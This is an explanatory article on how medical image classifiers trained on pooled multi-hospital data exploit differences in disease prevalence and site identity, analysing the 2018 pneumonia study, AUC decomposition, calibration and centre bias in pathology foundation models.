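# How classifiers use the source of their data: site identity, prevalence and what a model learns

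## Pooled data, prevalence and site identity

A classifier is a program that estimates the probability that an input, such as a chest radiograph, belongs to a given category, such as "pneumonia". Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting its parameters until its estimates fit the labels. When the examples come from several places and the label is more common in some than in others, the place helps predict the label. A model that can identify the hospital from an image may then base its estimate partly on the hospital, and this can stop being useful when the model is used elsewhere. The best-known demonstration, from 2018, involved pneumonia detectors trained on radiographs from two American hospital systems.

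### What training asks of a classifier

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, formally define the task as estimating P(Y | X), the probability of the label Y given an image X. Under this definition, the model may use any part of the image, including the lungs, a metal marker in the corner and the grain that a particular scanner leaves.

During training, a loss function measures the error in each estimate. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

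Suppose Hospital A and Hospital B each contribute 1,000 radiographs to a training set, and 400 of Hospital A's and 100 of Hospital B's are labeled "pneumonia". Prevalence is the share of a source's examples that have the positive label, so it is 40% at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B. The pooled data are all 2,000 images, with an overall prevalence of 25%. An example's site identity is the hospital, or the department within it, that the example came from. "Source" is a broader term that also covers a scanner, an annotator, a dataset or a text-generating model.

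Many calculations about classifiers are simpler in log-odds than in probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Hospital A's prevalence corresponds to odds of 2 to 3 and log-odds of −0.41, and Hospital B's corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20. Before anyone examines the image, the odds of pneumonia are therefore six times as high for an image from Hospital A as for one from Hospital B.

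### Why developers pool data, and why the label rates differ

Labelled medical images are scarce, which Castro and colleagues attribute largely to the cost of expert annotation and of the laboratory tests that confirm a diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that most large public collections come from a single institution or health system: MIMIC-CXR from one Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health. They consider multi-centre, internationally representative datasets the most powerful remedy for bias, but not yet a feasible one. Pooling existing datasets gives developers more examples and a wider range of patients and machines, but it also combines sources with different prevalences in one training set.

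Part of the difference comes from the patients. A hospital with a large intensive care unit will X-ray more people with pneumonia than an outpatient clinic does, and MIMIC-CXR over-represents critically ill patients. Referral also affects which patients enter a dataset. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, where doctors biopsy a lesion only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Developers can also change prevalence by rebalancing the classes before training.

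Differences in labelling can change the recorded rate of a disease even when the patients are the same. Two centres in an international project may follow different grading scales, or one may employ senior radiologists and the other trainees. Many large radiograph collections take their labels from software that processes radiologists' written reports, and the software makes mistakes. In a MIMIC-CXR example reproduced by Rafferty and Rajan, the radiologist reported no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image positive for pneumonia. Collections also handle doubtful findings differently. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a label, while ChestX-ray14 often records such findings as positive or negative. In the selection that Rafferty and Rajan drew from four public collections, pneumonia made up 9.0% of the labels from MIMIC-CXR and 1.9% of those from ChestX-ray14, although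 their undersampling may have shifted both figures.

Sicker patients and looser labels can both raise a hospital's rate of positive labels, but they are different kinds of statistical shift. Sicker patients are a case of label shift, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as a change in P(Y), the overall label rate, while P(X | Y), the appearance of patients with a given label, stays the same. Looser labels are a case of concept shift, in which P(Y | X) changes because diagnostic criteria or outcome definitions differ, so the same image would receive a different label at each hospital. Under either shift, a model trained on pooled data can use the hospital to predict the label if one hospital's images carry the positive label more often.

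### Comparing pairs, at home and away

Studies of such models mostly report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts how Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area is equivalent to Wilcoxon's U, a much older rank statistic.

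The pooled data of the two invented hospitals contain 500 positive and 1,500 negative images, which make 750,000 pairs of one positive and one negative image. Both images come from the same hospital in 330,000 pairs and from different hospitals in the other 420,000. In those 420,000 pairs, the positive image comes from Hospital A in 360,000 and from Hospital B in only 60,000. More than half of the comparisons used to calculate the pooled AUC are therefore between patients at different hospitals, which a radiologist working at either hospital rarely needs to make.

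An internal test uses unseen images from the sources that supplied the training set, while an external test uses images from a source absent from training, such as a Hospital C. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, internal validation checks reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation checks whether performance carries over to other places or times, but even a good external result does not prove that a model will work everywhere.

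A test set can cover many hospitals and still be internal. If developers shuffle the images of Hospitals A and B together and set a fifth of them aside for testing, the test set has the same two sources as the training set, in the same proportions and with roughly the same prevalences. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models that predict difficult gallbladder operations, does not count multicentre recruitment as external validation if the developers randomly divided pooled patients. The law firm King & Spalding reports that, under American guidance of December 2024, test data should generally come from multiple sites other than those used for training and tuning. A January 2025 draft from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that developers also explain performance across geographic sites and data-collection equipment.

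### How this differs from overfitting

Overfitting is a familiar failure in machine learning. A model fits accidental patterns in its training examples and performs worse on examples it has not seen. Developers test models on held-out data to detect this.

A model that relies on the hospital can still do well on that test, because prevalence among the held-out images is still about 40% at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B. Raising its scores for Hospital A improves its results on new patients for the same reason that it did on the old ones. The model has learned a real pattern at those two hospitals, but the pattern is absent at Hospital C. There, the model may raise or lower its scores depending on which training hospital's images C's images resemble, and that resemblance may have nothing to do with how many of C's patients are ill.

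*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. A rule built on overfitting features works on the training data but fails on new data from the same distribution, while a shortcut works on both and fails only when the distribution changes. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures arranged the same way, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. In the hospital case, the shortcut is site identity, which predicts the label in training but not where the model will be used.

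Whether a cue is spurious depends on the model's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious, however strong it is, when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. By that definition, the hospital is a spurious cue for a model meant to find pneumonia in lungs. But a doctor at Hospital A who wants the best estimate for the next patient can use the hospital's 40% prevalence, as long as that rate hasn't changed.

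A model can perform poorly on external data without having relied on site identity. Rafferty and Rajan trained each model on a single dataset, so the source of an image could not help predict its label, yet performance still fell sharply on other datasets. A DenseNet161 network trained on the Spanish collection PadChest had an average AUC across six findings of 0.944 on PadChest and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. Differences in scanners, image processing, patients and labels can cause a drop that large on their own. Showing that a model exploits prevalence requires a comparison that varies prevalence and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

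### The 2018 pneumonia study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by resampling their training data. They started with 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (MSH) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care (IU).

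| | NIH | MSH | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age (years) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Radiographs positive for pneumonia | 1,353 | 14,515 | 39 |
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| Setting | Not reported | Mostly portable inpatient scans | All outpatient |
| Origin of labels | Rule-based software applied to reports | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | Curators who read the reports |

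Zech and colleagues give two reasons why the pneumonia rate was so much higher at Mount Sinai than at the other sites. The first is that most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use at the bedside of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The NIH mix is unknown. The researchers infer a substantial outpatient share from the low pneumonia rate there, which is reasonable but not independent evidence. The second reason is that the Mount Sinai software marked an image positive whenever the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than the NIH or Indiana labels followed.

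The study had too little detail on the patients to determine how much each reason contributed. The other diagnoses suggest that labelling was not the only reason. Consolidation, a filling of the air spaces that often accompanies pneumonia, appeared in 59.7% of Mount Sinai's images and 4.2% of the NIH's, but lung nodules were less common at Mount Sinai, at 1.3% against 5.6%. A generous labelling rule alone would be unlikely to produce fewer nodules. A department can also serve as a source, just as a hospital can, because prevalence varied within Mount Sinai. There, 41.1% of portable scans from the inpatient wards were positive for pneumonia, against 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

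The researchers trained their networks on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on the two pooled, and for pneumonia they kept all of Indiana's images for the external test. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so every external AUC in the study has a wide margin of error. They split NIH and Mount Sinai patients into fixed groups for training, tuning and testing, with no patient in more than one group, and stopped training when performance on the tuning group no longer improved. They note that a network left to train indefinitely would have failed on unseen images from its own sites as well as at Indiana. The pooled model had an AUC of 0.931 on unseen images from its own two sites and 0.815 at Indiana, so overfitting is a poor explanation for the gap.

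The pooled model reached an AUC of 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone, where the hospital is the same for everyone, so it had learned something about the disease or about cues that vary within the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the study as a case of prediction "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

### When the effect arises

Site identity can inflate a model's results in this way only if prevalence differs between the sources. If Hospitals A and B both had a prevalence of 25%, knowing the hospital would leave the estimate for an image at 25%, and a network would gain nothing by recognising the hospital, even perfectly.

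The network must also be able to identify the source from the input. It isn't told which hospital an image came from, so the image itself has to contain that information, in a marker, a border, a contrast setting or some subtler trace of the machine. If images from two hospitals were indistinguishable by source, the network couldn't use the shortcut, whatever the hospitals' prevalences.

Finally, using the source has to lower the training loss. In the invented example, a model that cannot detect any sign of the disease does best by answering 25% for every image, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.562. If it can recognise the hospital and answers 40% or 10% accordingly, the average falls to 0.499, so training pushes the parameters towards using the hospital. The benefit shrinks as the medical evidence in the image becomes clearer. A model already certain and correct about every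 patient would gain nothing from recognising the hospital, but pneumonia is seldom that clear on a chest radiograph.

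## Why site identity improves predictions on pooled data

Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with new evidence, determines how far a prediction should shift once the hospital is known. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) gives the rule in log-odds for two classes whose features are independent within each class. The log-odds of a class are its starting log-odds plus one term per feature, which measures how much more common the feature's value is in that class than in the other. For a chest radiograph, the starting odds are the odds of pneumonia at the patient's hospital.

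### The site offset

Write f for the findings in the lungs, s for the site and π(s) for the site's prevalence. Then

log-odds(pneumonia | f, s) = ln[P(f | pneumonia, s) / P(f | no pneumonia, s)] + ln[π(s) / (1 − π(s))]

The first term is the evidence from the findings. The ratio inside it compares how often such findings occur in patients with pneumonia and in patients without it. If pneumonia looks alike at every site, and so do lungs without it, the ratio does not depend on s, and the formula becomes

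log-odds(pneumonia | f, s) = evidence from the findings + site offset

A site's offset is the log-odds of its prevalence. In the 2018 pneumonia study, prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so the offsets are −0.65 and −4.41. The difference of 3.76 means that the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH.

Suppose an image's findings multiply the odds of pneumonia by 3. At Mount Sinai, the odds rise from 0.52 to 1.56, a probability of about 61%. At the NIH, they rise from 0.012 to 0.036, a probability of about 3.5%. Each estimate is correct for its own hospital. An NIH image would reach 61% only if its findings multiplied the odds by about 128.

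A network receives only the image, x, and has to infer the site from it. The best prediction is then an average over the sites, with each site weighted by its probability given the image:

P(pneumonia | x) = sum over sites of P(s | x) × P(pneumonia | x, s)

If an image has a 90% probability of coming from Mount Sinai, the prediction is 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 3.5%, or about 55%. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital almost without error, so for their images the weighted average is nearly the same as the prediction for the true hospital.

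Without any marker or scanner trace, the network would have to fall back on the pooled prevalence, which is 10.3% across the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The same findings would then give a probability of about 26%, too low for Mount Sinai and far too high for the NIH. Even then, the findings provide a little information about the site. Mount Sinai supplied 27% of the pooled images, but an image whose findings triple the odds of pneumonia has a 38% chance of coming from there, because pneumonia is more common there. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about patient groups, which a network's internal features can reveal simply because the disease is more common in one group than in another. Recovering the hospital from a network's features therefore does not prove that the network uses the hospital as a shortcut.

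The assumption that pneumonia looks the same everywhere is unlikely to hold exactly. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, recount that the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall saw similar failures with data from three sites and blamed differences in the conditional probabilities, which are the P(f | …) terms above. At Mount Sinai, very sick inpatients may have had more visible pneumonia, which would make the findings stronger evidence there. The liberal labelling rule probably also added doubtful cases to the positives, which would make the findings weaker evidence. Either way the offset remains, but the hospital also affects how much weight a finding deserves.

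### Why training produces the offset

Recognising the hospital lowers a network's average cross-entropy loss, as in the example of Hospitals A and B, and the individual training steps push the network towards doing so. The derivative of the loss with respect to a prediction's log-odds is p − y, where y is 1 for a positive image and 0 for a negative one. Averaged over one hospital's images, this is the mean prediction minus the hospital's prevalence. A network that gave every image the pooled prevalence of 10.3% would be 24 percentage points too low at Mount Sinai and 9 too high at the NIH. If any feature distinguishes the two hospitals, training will use it to raise the log-odds at Mount Sinai and lower them at the NIH until the mean prediction at each hospital matches its prevalence.

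A stricter condition is calibration by groups. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) defines it as the requirement that, among the members of each group who receive a score of r, a share r have the disease. If the groups are hospitals, 20% of the Mount Sinai images scored 0.2 must be positive, and so must 20% of the NIH images scored 0.2. The average score in each group must therefore equal the group's prevalence.

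Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group, even without a constraint requiring it. They compared a model with an ideal predictor that knows both the features and the group. The model's average calibration error within groups is at most a small constant times the square root of its excess loss over that ideal, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The theorem covers cross-entropy, and the group does not have to be one of the model's inputs. But if the image contained no trace of the hospital, the excess loss could stay large and the bound would be weak.

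Liu and colleagues also point out that a calibrated model can still be a poor one. A model that gives everyone the average rate of their group is perfectly calibrated by group but cannot distinguish between patients in the same group. Calibration at each hospital is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to recognise pneumonia.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, do not assume that a network comes close to the ideal predictor, which real networks may never do. Suppose a small network can detect a group on which a larger network is badly calibrated. Adding the small network as a correction lowers the loss and makes the combined network only slightly larger. A network with nearly the lowest loss for its size can therefore be badly calibrated on such a group only if slightly larger networks can achieve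 a substantially lower loss. Because the loss cannot fall indefinitely, this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, minimising the loss calibrates the network on every sizeable group that a small network can identify. Błasiok and colleagues proved this for squared loss and extended it to losses such as cross-entropy, but they warn that it applies to the best network of a given size, not the one that a training algorithm finds.

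Kina and Petersen describe shortcut learning as a calibration problem. If a model is calibrated in training to two groups with different prevalences, it becomes overconfident in one and underconfident in the other when the prevalences are equal. Lasko and colleagues argue that blaming the model is unproductive, because an algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine and uses whatever predicts the label. They add that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why. This comparison holds for a patient's circumstances but is weaker for the hospital's name, which is the same for every patient a radiologist there sees.

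### The AUC of a site-only baseline

A site-only baseline shows how high an AUC a predictor can reach if it knows only the hospital. It gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. If we call every Mount Sinai image positive and every NIH image negative, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of all positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all negative images that do.

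The baseline ranks a random positive above a random negative when the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH, which has a probability of TPR × (1 − FPR). When both come from the same hospital the scores tie, which counts half. In the remaining pairs the baseline is wrong. Adding up,

AUC = TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ × [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

If the two hospitals had the same prevalence, TPR and FPR would be equal and the AUC would be 0.5.

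The test set of Zech and colleagues had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, Mount Sinai supplied about 2,869 of the 3,134 positives and 5,519 of the 27,316 negatives. Classifying every Mount Sinai image as positive and every NIH image as negative therefore gives a TPR of 0.916, an FPR of 0.202 and an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.861 for this baseline. The small difference probably arises because 34.2% is the prevalence in the whole Mount Sinai collection rather than in its test images. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for those test images imply a prevalence of about 35.8%, which raises the calculated AUC to 0.860.

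On the same test set, a network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.862, and one trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.773. A rule that ignored the image therefore matched the Mount Sinai network and beat the NIH network.

The baseline's score depends on the make-up of the test set as well as on the prevalences. With equal numbers of images from the two hospitals, the score would fall to 0.78. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) covers this dependence in general. Changing a group's share of the test set changes both its share of the positives and its share of the negatives, which changes which comparisons have the most weight in the pooled AUC.

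### Where the pooled model's 0.931 came from

The pooled network's AUC is 0.931 on images from both hospitals together, higher than its 0.805 on Mount Sinai images or its 0.733 on NIH images. The overall AUC can exceed both because it also counts pairs of images from different hospitals. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) introduced the name xAUC for the chance that a positive from one group outranks a negative from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes the overall AUC as a weighted sum of the two within-group AUCs and the two xAUCs. When the positives come from group A and the negatives from group B, which may be the same group, the weight is A's share of all positives times B's share of all negatives.

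In the joint test set, 18.5% of the pairs lie within Mount Sinai and 6.7% within the NIH. Another 73.1% set a Mount Sinai positive against an NIH negative, and only 1.7% do the reverse. About 75% of all pairs therefore compare images from different hospitals. If c is the AUC on those pairs, then

0.931 = 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 + 0.748 × c

which gives c ≈ 0.98. Zech and colleagues did not publish this figure. It is a calculation from their published AUCs and counts, as is the whole last column of the table below, apart from rounding in the inputs.

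| Predictor | Joint test set | Within Mount Sinai | Within NIH | Between hospitals (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.98 |
| Network trained on Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.89 |
| Network trained on NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.79 |
| Site-only baseline | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Pooling raised the joint AUC by 0.069 compared with training on Mount Sinai alone. Better ranking within the two hospitals accounts for less than 0.002 of that. The rest came from pairs of patients at different hospitals, where the pooled network did about as well as a rule that uses only the hospital. These figures are close to what a site offset would produce, but they do not prove that the network learned one. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone reached 0.89 on these pairs without training on any NIH images, perhaps because other signs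 of severe illness are much more common in Mount Sinai's images.

The offset can also cause ranking errors. Suppose an NIH patient has pneumonia, with findings that multiply the odds by 20, and a Mount Sinai patient does not, with findings that halve them. The predictions are about 20% and 21%, so the patient without pneumonia ranks higher. Such errors hardly affect the pooled AUC, because pairs in which the offset helps outnumber pairs in which it hurts by about 43 to 1. This ratio always equals the ratio between the two hospitals' odds of pneumonia.

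The difference matters most to a hospital when it sets a threshold. Zech and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 95% of the positive images in each test set, as a screening programme might. On the joint test set, the pooled network then correctly classified 70.6% of the negatives. With a separate threshold for each hospital, it correctly classified 45.1% of the negatives at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at the NIH. The joint figure is higher because the NIH supplied only about 8% of the positives. A single threshold could miss more than half of the NIH's positives and still catch 95% overall, while correctly classifying most of the NIH's many negatives.

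The same pattern appeared in breast screening. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network on American and British exams. In the American screening test set, 0.9% of exams showed cancer, compared with 31.4% in the British collection, which was enriched with cancers. The AUC was higher on the combined exams (0.945) than on the American (0.838) or British (0.892) exams alone, a result they call the AUC paradox. By the formula above, knowing only the country would give an AUC of 0.876 on the combined set. The network's AUC was also 0.367 higher for ranking British cancers above American non-cancers than for ranking American cancers above British non-cancers.

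To isolate the cause, Tsue and colleagues simulated two datasets, one with a prevalence of 20% and the other with 80%, and a model with an AUC of 0.7 on each. Adding a large constant to every score in the 80% dataset raised the combined AUC to 0.85, although the ranking of patients within each dataset did not change. Raising the scores in the 20% dataset lowered the combined AUC.

They then retrained the real network, drawing cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries. Its AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but the combined AUC fell to 0.920. A developer choosing by combined AUC would have picked the network that was worse in both countries.

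### What happens at a new hospital

Suppose all the images from an unfamiliar Hospital C resemble the NIH's, so the network applies the NIH's offset to them, but the prevalence of pneumonia at C is 10%. An image whose findings triple the odds then has a 25% chance of showing pneumonia, but the network predicts 3.5%. Every other prediction at C is too low by the same amount in log-odds.

These errors ruin calibration but do not change the AUC, because adding the same number to every patient's log-odds keeps the patients in the same order. As *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* notes, applying one increasing transformation to all scores cannot alter a ranking, but applying a different one to each group can. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict antibiotic resistance from the health records of four American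 medical centres. Adjusting the predictions to the prevalence at a centre left out of training improved calibration and did not change the AUC.

The AUC can fall if the cue varies among C's own images. In a hypothetical case, half of them carry a marker like Mount Sinai's and half look like the NIH's, regardless of who is ill. The findings alone would give an AUC of 0.80, with the evidence following normal curves of equal spread. In half of the pairs of one positive and one negative image, both images have the same cue, and the network ranks 80% of these pairs correctly. In a quarter of the pairs, only the positive image has the marker, and the network ranks almost all of them correctly. In the last quarter, only the negative image has it, and the network ranks about 8% correctly. The overall AUC drops to 0.67.

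If the cue is also associated with illness at C, it can raise the AUC instead. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a higher probability of pneumonia to images from portable scanners. Hospitals commonly use these scanners for their sickest patients, so the cue might also work well at other hospitals, but it would give a doctor little new information.

A network may also have learned the findings less well. Once the offset explains part of the labels, the difference p − y is close to zero for most NIH images, so they contribute little to further training. This need not matter with unlimited data and training, because the lowest loss still requires the network to use the findings fully. In practice the network may not use them fully, which would lower its AUC even at a hospital where the offset is constant.

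Zech and colleagues measured how inaccurate predictions can be at another hospital by plotting observed rates of pneumonia against predicted ones. A slope of 1 is ideal. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, to 10.4, for the reverse. Differences in prevalence alone could produce slopes of roughly this size. In the worked example, as the findings go from neutral to tripling the odds, the correct probability rises from 34.2% to 61% at Mount Sinai but only from 1.2% to 3.5% at the NIH. A network with the NIH's offset would therefore show a slope of about 11.5 at Mount Sinai, and one with Mount Sinai's offset would show a slope of about 0.09 at the NIH. Each of the tested networks had trained at a single hospital, so it had learned that hospital's prevalence but not how to tell hospitals apart.

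The pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana because most of the 0.931 came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals, and a test at Indiana alone contains none. The network ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as patients within each of its own hospitals, where its AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733. It also did better at Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital, which scored 0.756 (Mount Sinai) and 0.725 (NIH). The fall is therefore not evidence that pooling damaged the network, though readers often take it that way.

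Adding the Indiana images to the joint test set raised the pooled network's AUC slightly, from 0.931 to 0.934. Indiana supplied nearly 3,800 more negatives from a low-prevalence hospital, which added easy comparisons with Mount Sinai's positives. Mixing external images into the internal test set would therefore have hidden the problem.

The Indiana results do not establish that pooling helped, because there were only 39 positive images and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily: 0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled network, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH network. The pooled network also had more images to learn from, which could have improved its reading of the lungs even as the difference in prevalence inflated its internal score.

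## How networks read the site from an image

A network can apply a site offset because every step between the patient and the dataset leaves traces in the radiograph. A technician places a metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, and the token's appearance and position often differ between hospitals. Each scanner maker processes the raw signal in its own way, which affects contrast and grain. The hospital's archive may then compress the file, invert its colours or add text, and whoever publishes the dataset may resize and convert it again.

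### The 2018 site classifier

Zech and colleagues tested how much these traces reveal by training a network of the same design as their pneumonia detector to name the hospital system instead of the disease. On unseen images, it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 from the NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). Accuracy may have been lower for Indiana because it supplied only about 2,700 training images, compared with about 78,000 from the NIH. The researchers had reduced every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the traces survived a considerable loss of detail.

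They then looked for the parts of the image that identified the hospital. The network's last convolutional layer summarises an image as a 7 by 7 grid of regions, and the researchers calculated how confidently each region alone would assign the image to the NIH. In 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions assigned the image to the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The corners contributed most, and heatmaps of individual images highlighted the metal token. The grid may overstate how widely the evidence is spread, because each region can draw on pixels well outside its own area, so a token in one corner could affect several regions.

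A second network distinguished departments within Mount Sinai, correctly identifying all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The researchers discovered the reason only afterwards, when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text giving the side and the use of a portable scanner. A model trained entirely at Mount Sinai could therefore use the difference in pneumonia rates between the two departments.

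### Patches of eight pixels by eight

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested small regions more directly. They took equal numbers of radiographs from four collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH's and PadChest) and trained networks to identify an image's collection from a square at its centre. In the two-way task, the network only had to decide whether the image came from one of the first two collections or one of the last two.

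| Side of the square (pixels) | Share of the image | Two-way accuracy | Four-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 128 | 33% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 64 | 8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| 32 | 2% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 100% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 0.13% | 99.6% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% |

The smallest square has 64 pixels and lies far from any corner marker or border. It is also too small to show much anatomy, so the network probably relied on brightness, contrast or grain, although the experiment does not establish which. The two-way accuracy was almost perfect, so most of the four-way errors probably came from confusing MIMIC-CXR with CheXpert or NIH with PadChest.

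In this experiment, each hospital corresponds to one dataset. All the images in a dataset went through the same conversion before release, so part of the signal may come from that conversion and not from the hospital's equipment. A model trained on these datasets could use either. The difference matters more if the model will be used on images straight from a scanner, because those images will lack any trace of the conversion.

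Compton and colleagues also examined networks they had trained to detect disease. Such a network converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer makes the prediction from a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers took embeddings from 90 networks, one for each combination of nine labels and ten training sets, each a single collection or a pair. They fitted linear classifiers to predict from an image's embedding which collection it came from. These classifiers separated any of the four collections almost perfectly, including collections the network had not been trained on. The same embeddings gave only 70–80% accuracy for the disease the network had been trained to detect.

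Compton and colleagues fitted one classifier to images with the disease and another to images without it, to make sure that the embeddings did not reveal the hospital only through the disease. Patients with the same label can still differ between hospitals in age or other illnesses, but these differences are unlikely to be enough to separate the hospitals almost perfectly.

Even the networks trained on a single collection, which could not have learned a shortcut based on differences between hospitals, produced embeddings that separated the hospitals. Compton and colleagues also cite a study of hip radiographs by Badgeley and colleagues, in which the embeddings of an untrained network with random weights tended to cluster by scanner. Differences between sources are apparently large enough to survive almost any transformation of the image, even when training does not reward the network for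 preserving them.

### Stain and scanner in pathology

Images of tissue also carry traces of the laboratory that made them. A laboratory slices the tissue, stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, and scans the slide. Laboratories use different staining procedures, fluids and imaging equipment, so their images differ in colour and texture.

Developers in pathology now mostly build on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled images. The embeddings from these networks serve as input to smaller classifiers. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this pretraining rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, including the effects of stains and scanners as well as biology.

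de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared how strongly ten such models represent the two. They assembled 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings identified the centre with an accuracy of 93.2% to 99.3%, depending on the model, and the cancer type with an accuracy of 68.9% to 83.0%.

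Their Robustness Index measures which of the two has more influence on the arrangement of the embeddings. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. Summed over all patches, the index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

In this dataset, two patches drawn at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. An index above 1 therefore means that biology has more influence than the centre. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Among the others, Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93. Newer versions were not always better, since Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and the original Phikon 0.84.

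### From a ratio to a benchmark

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, developed this approach into a benchmark called PathoROB, covering 20 foundation models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. PathoROB keeps the name "robustness index" but changes the formula. It ignores neighbours from the same slide and counts only those that share either the biology or the centre, but not both:

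index = (same biology, other centre) / [(same biology, other centre) + (other biology, same centre)]

PathoROB's new index runs from 0, where the centre dominates completely, to 1, where biology does. Suppose 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer type and its centre, 8 share only the type and 12 share only the centre. The original ratio is 38/42, or 0.90, which looks nearly balanced. The new index leaves out the 30 neighbours that share both, so it is 8/20, or 0.40. Those 30 provide no information about whether type or centre brought them close, but they pull the original ratio towards 1.

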